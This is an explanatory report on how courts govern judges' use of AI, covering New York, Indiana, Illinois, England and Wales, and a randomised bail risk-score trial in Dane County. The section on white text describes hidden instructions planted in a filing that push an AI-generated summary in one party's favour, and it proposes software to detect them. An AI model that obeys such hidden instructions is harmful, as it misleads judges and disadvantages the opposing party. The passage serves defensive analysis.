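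If the two products came to rely on the same models and legal database, a precedent missing from the brief might also be missing from the judge's memo, and the judge would take the agreement as confirmation. Confidentiality is another concern, because Learned Hand handles unpublished drafts and samples of how individual judges write, which any lawyer appearing before those judges would want to see. Pablo Arredondo, whom Clio hired to lead its expansion into the courts, has said that technology for judges must respect their independence. There is no sign that Clio intends to mix the two businesses, but a contract that forbids it would protect the courts better than a statement of principle.

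California's rule already helps a little by requiring courts to keep nonpublic material out of public systems. It counts a system as public if anyone other than judges and court staff can see what the court enters or use it to train AI. "Court staff" includes contractors working for the court, which might cover the engineers who maintain the tool but probably not employees who build products for lawyers.

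Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, propose that the judiciary control a secure space where judges can test leading models. Courts could choose the test cases, keep the error counts and compare several products on the same motions, which a pilot of one company's tool does not allow. They would have to pay for staff to run it, though, and a court short of research attorneys may find it easier to buy a finished product.

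## State policies: approved tools, data rules and one circuit judge's published limits

California's rule leaves each trial court to write its own AI policy, but New York has a single policy for every judge and employee in its state courts. Joseph Zayas, the chief administrative judge, announced it on 10 October 2025. The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) calls the policy the first of its kind, which slightly overstates its novelty because its drafters borrowed from a handful of earlier court policies. The policy goes further than the federal guidance because judges must follow it and anyone can read it.

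### New York's list of approved tools

The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) reproduces the court system's AI policy in full and explains the reasoning of the advisory committee that drafted it. The policy covers everything judges and staff do on court-owned devices and any court work they do on their own devices. It names judges and employees but not interns. This may be a gap, since a law school intern produced the errors in Judge Neals's opinion. New York's judicial conduct rules partly fill it by requiring judges to hold everyone they direct to the standards that apply to judges.

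Judges and staff may use only the generative AI products that the courts' Division of Technology and Court Research has approved, and only after a training course. *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026) lists three required courses, including one titled "AI and Sensitive Info Don't Mix". Anyone who produces a document with AI must review it thoroughly for errors and bias. A judge or supervisor can still forbid an approved tool for a particular task.

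New York's AI rules are looser for lawyers than for these judges. Under a statewide rule in force since June 2026, lawyers can use any AI tool without special training, as long as their filings are accurate. In the federal Tenth Circuit, lawyers face a stricter rule than judges do.

Unless the court system controls the model and keeps its data away from any public model, users may not enter confidential information, including docket numbers and the parties' names, or upload any document filed in court, even a public one. The drafters explain that a judge might seal the file later, or a lawyer might have forgotten to redact something private. If the employee in the age-discrimination case files a brief with her home address in it, the court can replace the brief on the docket, but it cannot get the address back from a chatbot's developer once someone has uploaded the brief.

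These rules made ChatGPT nearly useless for casework. The free version was on the October 2025 list, but law clerks were not allowed to enter a party's name. By May 2026 the technology division had removed it from the list and blocked it on court devices, according to Lebovits, a trial judge in Manhattan. Most users are left with Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general chatbot that runs inside the court system's own Microsoft account. More than 200 judges and employees tested it in a two-month pilot, and early feedback was mostly positive.

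The policy describes general-purpose chatbots, public or private, as unsuitable for legal research and writing because they may invent citations. Yet the May 2026 list of approved tools includes such chatbots and no specialised research product, which leaves judges without an approved AI tool suited to legal research.

It is also unclear how firmly the policy rules out general chatbots for this work. The sentence describing them as unsuitable is in an explanatory section, not among the mandatory rules. The committee's separate ethics recommendations also let judges use approved tools to help with research and drafting opinions. A law clerk who read both documents could reasonably conclude that asking Copilot Chat for a draft is unwise but allowed.

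In the summer of 2024, the courts had nearly 100 judges, law clerks, court attorneys and librarians test four specialised products, and a majority wanted the court system to buy the Lexis and Westlaw versions. The technology division then checked the security of both. The Lexis product passed, but the Westlaw product failed because it ran outside a secure government network. Its owner, Thomson Reuters, expected to fix this around late 2025.

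Lebovits reports that the court system is still reviewing both products, and he wants it to invest in them. He says judges in 47 other states have Westlaw's AI tool. That figure comes from the seller, which reported that courts in 94% of states had adopted the tool, and it may count states where only one court has done so. Lebovits also writes that the whole federal judiciary has had the tool since April 2025, but some federal judges said in the Northwestern survey that December that they were still waiting for access to such tools.

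One clear advantage of central control is that AI use is easier to investigate than when everyone in chambers picks their own chatbot. Microsoft logs Copilot Chat prompts and responses, and court administrators can retrieve the logs. If an order like the one in Mississippi were issued in New York, investigators would not have to rely on anyone's memory of what a law clerk had typed. Lebovits advises judges to treat their prompts as institutional records, not private notes. But the logs could also let administrators read a judge's thoughts about a pending case, and the October 2025 policy contains no specific protection against that.

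### Delegating drafting but not judgment

Under the policy, judges may not delegate their decisions to anyone or anything. As Lebovits puts it, "A judge may delegate drafting, but never judgment." The advisory committee's ethics recommendations also say that judges may draft and edit with approved tools but must base the decision on the record, the law and their own analysis.

The committee also recommends that judges never use generative AI to investigate the facts or add to the evidence, and it cautions that some AI output may amount to improper outside advice. In New York, a judge may consult a disinterested legal expert only after telling the parties who the expert is, and the parties must get a copy of any written advice and a chance to respond. Judges can talk more freely to court staff whose job is to help them decide cases. Lebovits notes that an AI tool does not naturally fit either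 description. If a judge asks Copilot Chat whether a novel claim should succeed and the answer changes the judge's mind, the losing side can fairly complain that it never saw the argument.

Another recommendation is that judges and staff not rely on AI to confirm that a cited case exists or a quotation is accurate. This would stop a law clerk from using one chatbot to check another. It may be too cautious about invented cases, which AI checkers find quite reliably, but it makes sense for subtler errors, such as wrong page references, which GPT-5 often missed in tests by Liu and colleagues.

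All of this is advice. The state's Advisory Committee on Judicial Ethics, which answers judges' questions about the conduct rules, did not help write it and had not issued an opinion on AI by the end of 2025.

Drafting is harder to separate from judgment in the reasons for a ruling than in the result. Suppose the judge has decided that the age-discrimination case should go to trial and asks the tool for a draft order. The tool could base the order on the supervisor's remark about the employee's age, or on evidence that younger workers with worse records kept their jobs. The judge may find either reason good enough and sign, but the tool will have chosen between them, and that choice affects how the lawyers prepare for trial and how other judges read the ruling. A judge can avoid this by giving the tool the reasons along with the result.

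### What approval leaves out

The policy states that the technology division's approval of a product covers only its technical safety, and that an approved product may still be wrong for a particular task. The people who use the product and their supervisors decide whether it suits the task.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, July 2026) analyses New York's rules and guidance on legal AI. Williams works at the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court. The paper argues that New York tells people to understand a tool's limits and check its output, yet nobody has measured how often a given tool fails at a given legal task. In Williams's view, the legal system has relied on procedure (training, checklists and a duty to review) in place of this evidence. Most of the paper is about lawyers, but the argument applies equally well to judges.

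New York's own trials support this criticism. In a survey, the people who tested research products in 2024 agreed that the time saved would probably outweigh the time spent correcting errors, but the New York State Unified Court System published no error counts or timings from the trial. Its account of the Copilot Chat pilot likewise describes feedback but does not report accuracy. The security check was not meant to measure accuracy either, and the Lexis product that passed it gave accurate answers only 65% of the time in the Stanford study.

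Williams wants evidence on how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. The last of these can matter most. In a hypothetical example, one tool writes 1,000 research memos, 100 of which cite a case that does not exist, and a citation check catches 99 of them. Another tool writes 1,000 deposition summaries, 20 of which leave out an important fact, but reviewers notice only 10 of these because omissions are harder to spot. The summary tool fails a fifth as often, but 10 of its errors reach the judge, compared with one from the memo tool.

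Evidence that a tool suits a task would therefore have to be specific to that tool and task. To test Copilot Chat on deposition summaries, a court could take 100 old depositions and have experienced law clerks agree on the facts that a good summary of each must include. The court would then run the tool on all 100 depositions, count the missing and mistaken facts, and grade each error by whether it could change a ruling. The sample should include some scanned or badly formatted transcripts, because results on clean text may not hold for them.

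The court would also set a maximum error rate for the task, record the model's version and repeat the test after every major update. The approved-tool list could then state, for example, that a product is suitable for typed depositions under 200 pages but not for scanned exhibits. Such entries would also help limit what the New York committee calls "function creep", when a tool approved for a narrow administrative job is gradually used for more important work.

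Few courts could do this testing alone. At least one New York judge, in Saratoga County, has improvised reliability tests while deciding a dispute, but Williams thinks trial judges shouldn't have to. He wants computer scientists to build shared benchmarks and software that lets a court run standard tests on its own confidential files.

He takes technology-assisted review as his model, in which lawyers use software to find the relevant documents in a large collection. Courts have accepted it for more than a decade because people can measure how well it works. The collection is fixed, and reviewers can label a sample by hand to estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. A summary is harder to score because experts may disagree about which facts belong in it.

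Williams goes further at one point and argues that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents because each one is unique. That seems too strong and is hard to reconcile with his own call for error rates. A court cannot know from a test on 100 summaries whether the next one is sound, but it can estimate how often to expect a serious omission, and it needs that estimate before it approves the task.

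### Indiana's three kinds of model

Indiana's supreme court chose to advise trial courts on AI rather than set a single rule. O'Malley (2026), in *From Guardrails to Toolkit*, explains that the trial courts are organised by county. Some can rely on a large county technology department, while others hire their own contractors. The court's AI Governance Committee therefore wrote model terms that local judges can adopt, change or reject. The committee cautions against a complete ban because everyday programs such as Microsoft Office now contain AI.

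The model terms encourage judges to consider which types of court data people could enter into an open model, a closed model, or a closed and sequestered one. O'Malley does not define these terms, but their likely meanings are fairly clear. An open model is probably a public service whose developer may keep what users enter. Programmers also use "open" for models that anyone can download and run privately, which could confuse a judge choosing software. A closed model keeps an organisation's data out of public training, like New York's private models. A sequestered model presumably also keeps the data separate from everyone else's, in a space that only the court can access.

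Suppose a judge wants a timeline of a 400-page sealed custody file that includes a psychologist's report on a nine-year-old. Uploading the file to an open model would be a breach, however good the timeline was. Removing the child's name would not help much, because the school, the dates and the parents' jobs could identify the family in a small county.

A closed model would keep the report out of the training data for public models, but judges also seal files to limit who can read them inside the courthouse. If the software saves the upload to a shared folder, or if administrators can search the logs, more people may be able to see the report than the judge intended. Lebovits notes that Microsoft's tools may store uploaded files in the user's online folder. Deleting the sealed file later would then also require finding and deleting that copy.

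A closed and sequestered model would suit the file best, provided that only the people working on the case can open it and the system deletes the upload when they finish. The timeline would need to be sealed like the file because it would contain the same confidential information.

Other people who work with the court may also hold the psychologist's report. O'Malley advises judges who run probation departments, or programmes that appoint someone to speak for a child in court, to consider whether their policy should cover those offices too. A policy limited to chambers would not stop a volunteer in one of these programmes from pasting the report into a chatbot at home. AI companies are also already trying to sell to probation departments.

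New York's blanket ban on putting filed documents into public tools is cruder than Indiana's approach but easier to follow, because a clerk doesn't have to work out how sensitive each document is. Indiana's approach could let a court use a public tool on harmless documents, but it depends on someone sorting the documents correctly and understanding the product. The committee's buyer's guide tells judges not to rely only on vendors' security claims, but a judge in a small county may have little other information.

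A court that wants more control can build its own tools. New York's list includes Microsoft's Azure AI Services, which programmers for the court system can use to build and run software in the system's own government cloud account. They could decide who sees a sealed file and how long it is kept, although Microsoft would still supply the underlying service. A statewide court system can employ programmers for this work, but a single county court probably cannot.

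### Judge Smith's published limits

Illinois has had a statewide AI policy since January 2025. Its supreme court does not require lawyers to disclose AI use in a pleading, the document that sets out a claim or defence. Lebovits calls the policy comparatively lenient and groups it with rules under which people need only take responsibility for what they file.

In August 2026 Sarah Smith, a trial judge in Madison County's circuit court, published a standing order that limits her own use of AI. National Law Review describes it as one of the first known orders in the state to disclose how a judge uses AI.

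The order treats AI as a "productivity tool" for administrative work and drafting, such as editing text and summarising materials. The judge still makes the decisions, which for Smith include establishing the facts and deciding how the law applies to them. She mainly uses Westlaw CoCounsel, which had recently become available in her circuit. She uses it to research the law, organise complex cases and test a holding (the legal rule a court relied on to decide a case) against other cases for weaknesses.

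A version of the same product failed New York's security check, so a New York judge could not have used it for the same work. Smith reduces the risk by not entering confidential information. She said a future version of the order might address confidential information.

Smith published the order partly out of fairness. She already required lawyers to tell their opponents when they used AI to answer the other side's written questions, summarise client records or generate evidence, and she thought they were entitled to expect the same of her. She was also responding to the growing number of judicial orders with AI-generated citations. She hoped that explaining what she does would reduce suspicion about judges' use of AI, teach local lawyers to use it responsibly and lessen the stigma around it.

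Those lawyers can hold Smith to the order. If a ruling overlooks testimony, the losing side can ask whether she read the transcript or a summary of it, a question that would seem like an accusation if the judge had never mentioned AI. But the order describes her practice in general, so a party still cannot tell whether AI summarised their own case. Smith can also rewrite the order whenever she likes, and other judges may have no such order.

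### Faults that one courtroom cannot see

Suppose an update causes a popular research tool to leave dates out of its summaries. Smith might notice, because she knows her cases, and she could immediately stop using the tool and recheck her recent orders. A technology office probably would not notice, since its staff do not compare rulings with transcripts. But once someone told them, they could block the tool on every court device, as New York did with ChatGPT, and check the logs to see which chambers had used it.

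A state supreme court can require every judge to obey the block and report similar errors, which neither a technician nor a fellow trial judge has the authority to do. It is less able to keep up with software that changes every few months. New York sensibly lists its approved products in an appendix that officials can revise without rewriting the policy.

A standing committee could compare reports from many courtrooms and find patterns in errors, such as missing dates, that individual judges may dismiss as isolated slips. The Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced such a committee on 24 November, with 18 members and Smith as vice-chair. Its chair is Jeffrey Goffinet, a retired judge who co-chaired the court's earlier AI task force. Nine members are sitting judges, including two trial judges from Cook County, which contains Chicago.

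The committee will study privacy and security risks, develop safeguards and ethical standards, look for ways to streamline court work, recommend training and oversight, and report regularly to the supreme court. The announcement does not mention collecting reports of AI errors from judges, though this would fit easily within the committee's task of monitoring new technology.

One of its members works for Spellbook, which makes generative AI for lawyers. New York's advisory committee also includes a lawyer from Microsoft, which makes the state's main approved chatbot. There is no sign of improper influence in New York. The Microsoft lawyer served on the subcommittee on bias, not the one that drafted the policy, and the technology division approves the products. People who work for AI companies also know things that judges do not. Still, both committees should publish a rule on when such members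 must step aside.

Wisconsin's committee plans to begin with the circuit (trial) courts. Third Branch eNews' *Committee explores role of artificial intelligence in Wisconsin courts* reports that the committee started reviewing a proposed interim policy at its first meeting, on 23 September 2025. The trial courts are a good place to start because trial judges make findings of fact from testimony. Appeals courts usually defer to those findings, so if a faulty AI summary has influenced one, the trial judge may be the last person with a real chance to notice.

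## England and Wales: one oversight body for every judicial AI tool

England and Wales has a steering group that must examine each AI tool before judges can use it, whereas the Illinois committee studies AI and reports to the state's supreme court. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* sets out the group's role. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the statement on 9 October 2026, a month before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. It commits the judiciary to a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports judges' decisions and does not replace them.

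The statement guides senior judges in their work with the Judicial Office, which supports the judiciary; His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts; and the Ministry of Justice, the government department that HMCTS belongs to. A companion document, the October 2025 guidance, gives individual judges practical advice.

### What the statement requires

The statement has five core principles, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026). The first requires any use of AI to respect the judiciary's duty to keep the justice system sound and uphold the rule of law. That principle alone gives judges little guidance, because one judge could argue that faster rulings serve justice and another that untested software harms it. Two more specific rules provide most of the practical guidance.

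One rule is that AI must not determine the outcome of a case or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion", as quoted by the news site Legal Cheek. The ban on displacing reasoning matters more, since hardly anyone proposes letting software decide cases. It would also cover a judge who decides the result and has the tool supply the reasons. But displacement is a matter of degree. A judge who asks a tool for the weaknesses in a claimant's case and adopts two of the five it lists has still done some of the analysis.

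The other rule requires the responsible judicial office holder, a term that also covers magistrates and tribunal members, to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. The US interim guidance only recommends verification. Under the English rule, the office holder also "remains fully accountable" (quoted in full in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

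How much work this involves depends on what "verify" means. Suppose software transcribes a ten-hour hearing. Verifying the whole transcript means listening for ten hours, and nobody would bother with the software if they had to do that. Verifying only the passages the judge quotes in the judgment might take twenty minutes, but it would miss an error in a passage the judge skipped because the transcript made it look unimportant. A useful standard would specify the check for each kind of task.

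### How a tool reaches a judge

In England and Wales, an employment tribunal would hear the age-discrimination claim from the earlier example. Suppose HMCTS wants to give tribunal judges a tool that builds chronologies from the parties' documents.

The proposal goes to the steering group, which Birss chairs as lead AI judge. The statement makes this group the "sole route" for overseeing the development, piloting and deployment of AI tools, so neither HMCTS nor a tribunal can start a project on its own. According to Scottish Legal News' *England* (October 2026), the group assesses legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or a new use can proceed. The chronology tool would therefore need a second assessment before anyone used it to draft judgments. The group's review is broader than the security check behind New York's approved-tool list.

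A pilot in a controlled setting would probably come next. The judiciary has already run pilots on seven kinds of work: summarising, transcribing, redacting, writing in accessible language, building chronologies, analysing documents, and administrative or leadership tasks. Leadership tasks are presumably the management duties of judges who run a court, such as planning and reporting.

Scottish Legal News describes the early pilots as focusing on lower-risk applications. That description fits a staff report better than redaction. If a family court's judgment mentions a child's name 60 times and the software removes 59 of those mentions, the remaining one still identifies the child, even though the software was 98% accurate.

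The pilots tested how reliable the tools were, how much human checking they needed and how to handle sensitive material. The lessons shaped the statement, but neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports any figures. Publishing them would help judges apply the verification rule if they showed, for example, that chronologies need a full check and accessible rewrites only a light one.

A tool that does well can become an approved tool, and judges may use only approved tools for judicial work. An approved tool must store its data in the UK, have enterprise data protection (broadly, contract terms and controls that keep an organisation's data separate from the public version of the service) and work with web access disabled. Disabling web access keeps a judge's questions from reaching outside search engines and stops the tool from bringing in news stories that neither party put before the court.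 However, the tool then cannot look up recent law unless someone connects it to a legal database.

The Judicial College, which trains judges, then provides in-person and online courses, guidance and recordings. Judges can escalate problems to the steering group. Like a state's standing committee, the group could connect complaints from different courts. Because tools can be deployed only through the group, it could also withdraw a faulty one everywhere. It will act more slowly if its members are reluctant to admit that they approved a bad product, which is a reason to have someone outside the group read the complaints too.

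The judiciary will keep reviewing its whole approach as pilots and daily use reveal new risks. The main drawback of a single approval route is delay. If approval takes a year, some judges will wait, but others may try a public chatbot on their phones.

### When a ministry supplies the tool

Judges in England and Wales are independent of ministers, but ministers control much of the money for courts. The government and the judiciary agreed £2.785 billion for courts and tribunals in 2026/27, according to Nation.Cymru's *Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI* (2026). Lammy, the Justice Secretary, wants AI to help cut the case backlog.

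An earlier Scottish Legal News article, *England* (June 2026), describes the ministry's plan to test AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. The assistants would summarise documents, research precedents and identify cases that are ready for trial. Ministers hope they will save thousands of hours of preparation. The ministry promised "highly controlled" tests and said AI would play no role in judicial decisions. Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, replied that "the devil is always in the details" and asked for clear guidance on safe use.

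One of those details is the choice of cases. If software marks a case as unready, a defendant in custody may wait months longer, even though the software has not determined guilt. The ban on determining outcomes might not cover this delay, but the ban on displacing judicial discretion should if a judge would otherwise have set the date.

The problem is harder when the ministry is a party. It is responsible for prisons, so a prisoner who sues over conditions may face the ministry in court while the judge reads a summary from software the ministry supplied. Even if no official interferes, a default setting of one page per side could cut much more from the prisoner's rambling statement than from the government lawyers' tidy one.

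The judge-led steering group is the main protection against this. The ministry can fund and build a tool, but it must go through the group before judges use it. Ministers accept the principle. Sarah Sackman, a justice minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that the judiciary is constitutionally independent and has its own policies on AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025).

Approving a tool once may not be enough, because the supplier can change it afterwards. The group would also need to control updates and default instructions, and to prevent ministry officials from seeing the logs of what judges type. Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the country's most senior judges, argues that judges must be free of "hidden dependencies that shape the answer" before they have finished reasoning. The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice* reports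 her warning in a lecture that technology nobody in the court can inspect or challenge could capture a court system that still looks independent.

Relying on private companies raises a similar concern. ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?* describes a report by Natalie Byrom, who argues that family courts and the government increasingly rely on privately owned technology by default. The steering group will find it harder to refuse a tool if the courts have no other supplier and a growing backlog.

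### What judges may ask AI to do

The October 2025 AI guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary applies to judges, their clerks and assistants, and other support staff. It lists summarising long texts, suggesting topics for presentations, handling emails and transcribing meetings as potentially useful applications of AI. It recommends against using AI for legal research that the user cannot verify independently. It also recommends against using it for legal analysis, because public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning. Their answers about the law often draw heavily on American and historic material, which makes them less useful in the courts of England and Wales.

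The best reason for drawing the line there is that AI is safest when the user would recognise a correct answer. In 2023, for example, Birss became the first known British judge to use ChatGPT to write part of a judgment, and he called it "jolly useful". According to Legal Cheek, he was about to do the task anyway and knew the answer, so he could tell whether the text was acceptable.

Summaries do not pass this test as easily. An experienced judge can recognise a correct paragraph of familiar law, but not a correct summary of a file she has never opened. The guidance is blunt about this: "Judges must always read the underlying documents."

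This rule protects litigants well, but it also means that summaries save much less time than they could. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired appeal judge who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, has suggested that courts could rely on AI summaries of witness statements for case management decisions, such as how many days a trial needs. That seems reasonable for estimating a trial's length, because a judge could correct most mistakes later. But the guidance makes no exception for such decisions, so judges would still have to read the statements unless the guidance changed.

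The ministry's plan for AI legal research in the Crown Court is also in tension with the guidance, which discourages such research in general. A tool that searches a maintained legal database would address part of the objection, since judges could open the cases it cites. The steering group would still have to explain to judges why this tool is acceptable.

The parties may not know whether a judge used AI in their case, because the guidance does not generally require judges to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. An employee who loses her claim could learn from the position statement which kinds of AI the judiciary has tested, but not whether a tool summarised her evidence.

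### Confidential papers and Copilot Chat

Judges must treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to all the world, so they may enter only information that is already public. The guidance also asks them to use work devices, turn off chat history where they can and refuse a phone app's requests for access to the device. A judge who accidentally discloses private information should tell their leadership judge and the Judicial Office, and report the disclosure as a data incident if it includes personal data.

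One reason given for these rules is probably overstated. According to the guidance, public chatbots remember every question and can use the information to answer other people. *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025), a post by barristers on the UK Human Rights Blog, reports that an AI expert sent in a rebuttal written by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. According to the rebuttal, conversations with the major chatbots are private to each user and do not train the models by default.

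The blog's author felt unable to check this without asking another chatbot, but reading each company's privacy terms would be simpler. The guidance's advice to turn off chat history to prevent companies from training on conversations implies that they may otherwise do so. Even Claude accepted, in its answer, the practical advice to treat a public chatbot as a public place.

Judges need a private AI tool for work with confidential papers. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI* reports that the previous guidance, from April 2025, highlighted Microsoft's Copilot Chat as such a tool. That version had a section on Copilot Chat, but the October version does not mention it. A judge who read only the October version would learn in detail what to keep out of ChatGPT, but nothing about which tools could safely handle a confidential file. The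 2026 conditions for approved tools fill part of this gap.

A private tool can still be wrong. Nation.Cymru reports on a review of a police decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match in Birmingham. The review found that Microsoft Copilot had invented an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham. A police report included the invented match, which helped to justify the ban.

### Text that only the software reads

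The October 2025 guidance also warns judges about white text, which is text that a computer can read but a person cannot see, such as white lettering on a white page. Software that extracts the words from a document passes the hidden text to the language model along with the rest.

This is dangerous because a language model receives both the document and the judge's request as text and does not reliably separate material to summarise from instructions to follow. A party could therefore hide words in a filing that push the summary in its own favour, whereas ordinary software errors can hurt either side.

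Reviewing the output alone may not expose this. Suppose hidden text in the employer's statement in the age-discrimination claim leads the AI to give the supervisor's remark half a sentence and the employer's explanation two paragraphs. A judge who checks each claim in the summary against its source will find nothing false, as with an omission.

Reading the original filing is a much better check, since the judge can see that the remark deserved more space in the summary. But the filing looks normal too, so the judge may blame the software and correct the summary without suspecting the party, and in that case the next judge to receive a document from the same source gets no warning.

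The conditions for approved tools offer little protection against instructions hidden in case files. Disabling web access blocks hidden instructions on web pages, but not those in a file stored on a secure UK server. The guidance stresses that judges are personally responsible for what they issue, including anything based on a manipulated summary, but it doesn't explain how to detect one. Software is better suited to detection. A court could use it to compare the words in each file with the words visible on the page and alert staff to any difference before the document reaches a model. The steering group could make this check a condition of approval and test it with harmless hidden text.

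The other side can also help find tricks, because it receives the same file and has a strong incentive to look for them. It is more likely to look if it knows the judge uses AI.

### Vos's prediction and the limit on machine decisions

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls before Birss, predicted in a May 2026 speech that lawyers and judges would use AI in every aspect of their work, and that it would make justice faster and its cost more proportionate (quoted in Inner Temple Library, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026). Legal Cheek reports that he has also said the public is likely to accept AI-made decisions in time.

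Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) reports that Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary, described the present position to a House of Lords committee as "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". She ruled out AI doing the judging.

Vos's prediction is consistent with the statement, because he was describing what people may come to accept, while the statement governs what judges may do now. If he is right, machine decisions would damage public confidence less, which would weaken one argument for the limit. Courts would still need an accountable person who can explain the ruling.

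Acceptance would probably also depend on the case. When someone ignores a claim for an unpaid bill, a court in England and Wales can already enter judgment without a judge weighing any evidence, and many people might not mind if software did it. A parent who is about to lose contact with a child would probably be less willing to accept a decision by software. Vos's prediction could therefore be right for undefended debt claims but wrong for disputes over child contact.

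The judiciary could relax its limit openly, through the review that the statement promises, but Sharp worries about an unannounced change, a "gradual drift" from standardised prompts and summaries to standardised risk scores and finally standardised outcomes. The steering group could check for this drift by recording how often judges depart from what a tool suggests. If they almost never did, the group would need to find out whether the tool's suggestions were nearly always right or judges were accepting them without deciding for themselves.

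## Does a judge's review catch the machine's errors?

A record of how often judges depart from a tool's suggestions would show how much the tool influences them, but not whether they were right to agree or disagree. Finding that out takes an experiment. The most thorough one from a real courtroom took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and tested a risk score, which is much simpler than a draft written by generative AI.

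### The Dane County trial

After an arrest in Dane County, a court commissioner (a judicial officer whom most of the research papers call a judge) holds a short first hearing. The commissioner can require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the commissioner is free to ignore.

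*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court employees calculated the score in every case but gave the commissioner a printout only if the case number was even. Only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not time a charge to get or avoid a printout. The commissioner always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

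Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases:

| Commissioner's decision and the score's recommendation | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Commissioner signature bond, score cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Commissioner cash bail, score signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

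Agreement rose from 69.9% without the printout to 75.5% with it. Most of the agreement in the group with the printout would have existed anyway, but the printout seems to have prevented nearly a fifth of the disagreements.

PBS Wisconsin followed one hearing in which the score may have tipped the decision. A man faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The commissioner, Brian Asmus, called the decision a "close call" and followed the score's recommendation of a signature bond. Two months later the man came to court with no new offences, but in October he broke the promise he had made under the bond. Whether the recommendation was good therefore depends on how long his case is followed.

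### Did the decisions get better?

A commissioner's decision counts as correct if they require cash bail from someone who would miss court or commit a crime without it, or simply release someone who would do neither. But nobody can see how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it.

Random assignment gets around much of this problem. In an invented example, suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would behave if released on a signature. That number cancels out when the groups are compared. If 560 people in the first group get signature bonds and behave, and 550 do in the second, then commissioners in the second group must have required cash from ten more people who did not need it.

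Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy when commissioners saw the score. Commissioners who saw it demanded cash unnecessarily about as often as those who did not, and about as many of their releases went wrong. The study also found no significant evidence that seeing the score helped commissioners reject its advice in the right cases.

The final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), are similar. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got signature bonds when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. Yet the share of all arrestees involved in new crime was 28% with the score and 27% without it, a difference that is probably due to chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities did not change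 significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons: the score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and bail rarely changed what people did. They estimate that the bail decision would have changed the behavior of only about 5% of arrestees. Bail's small effect can explain why crime did not fall, but of the two reasons, only the weak score can also explain why the commissioners' decisions were no better matched to the risks.

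Following the score every time would probably have been worse than the commissioners' decisions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the trial can only put limits on how much worse. When the score recommended cash bail and the commissioner chose a signature bond, the researchers could see how the person behaved. In the opposite case they could not, so they calculated the result twice, once assuming that all of these people would have behaved and once assuming that none would. Even with that uncertainty, the score alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily much more often than the commissioners did. Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied how bad an unnecessary demand for cash was relative to a release that went wrong, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad. The score alone was not clearly better anywhere in that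 range.

They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide each case. It was harsher than the commissioners too, although newer models might do better.

The commissioners were a useful check on the score because they refused many unnecessary demands for cash, but they would have decided about as well without the score.

The trial may have underestimated the score's effect, because the same commissioners handled both groups and any who had absorbed the formula's logic might have applied it to cases without a printout. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from the trial to simulate how biases can distort estimates of such effects. The foundation that funded the score's development also helped pay for the research, but the disappointing result makes it easier to trust that the researchers were independent.

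A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 county staff would print the score for every eligible person in custody. The final results were not available until four years later.

### From a risk score to a draft ruling

A draft ruling is easier to check than a risk score in one respect, because it contains dozens of statements about the past and a law clerk can compare most of them with the file. A commissioner has nothing to check a risk score against, since it predicts whether someone will return to court.

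Reviewing an AI summary or draft is harder in another respect. The commissioners learned about the case from the police and the lawyers, not from the score, but a judge who starts with an AI summary may learn most of what they know from the document they are supposed to be checking. The lawyers in Dane County also had the printout and could argue against it, while parties usually cannot see a draft written inside chambers.

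A related trial in Utah comes a little closer to the task of reviewing a memo. In the trial, reported in *Triage Score* (2026), judges in four counties made initial bail decisions from paper files, without a live hearing, and a random selection of the files included the score. Researchers could therefore read everything the judges had read. But the judges were reviewing a score rather than a memo, so the trial cannot measure how well they would catch a false statement.

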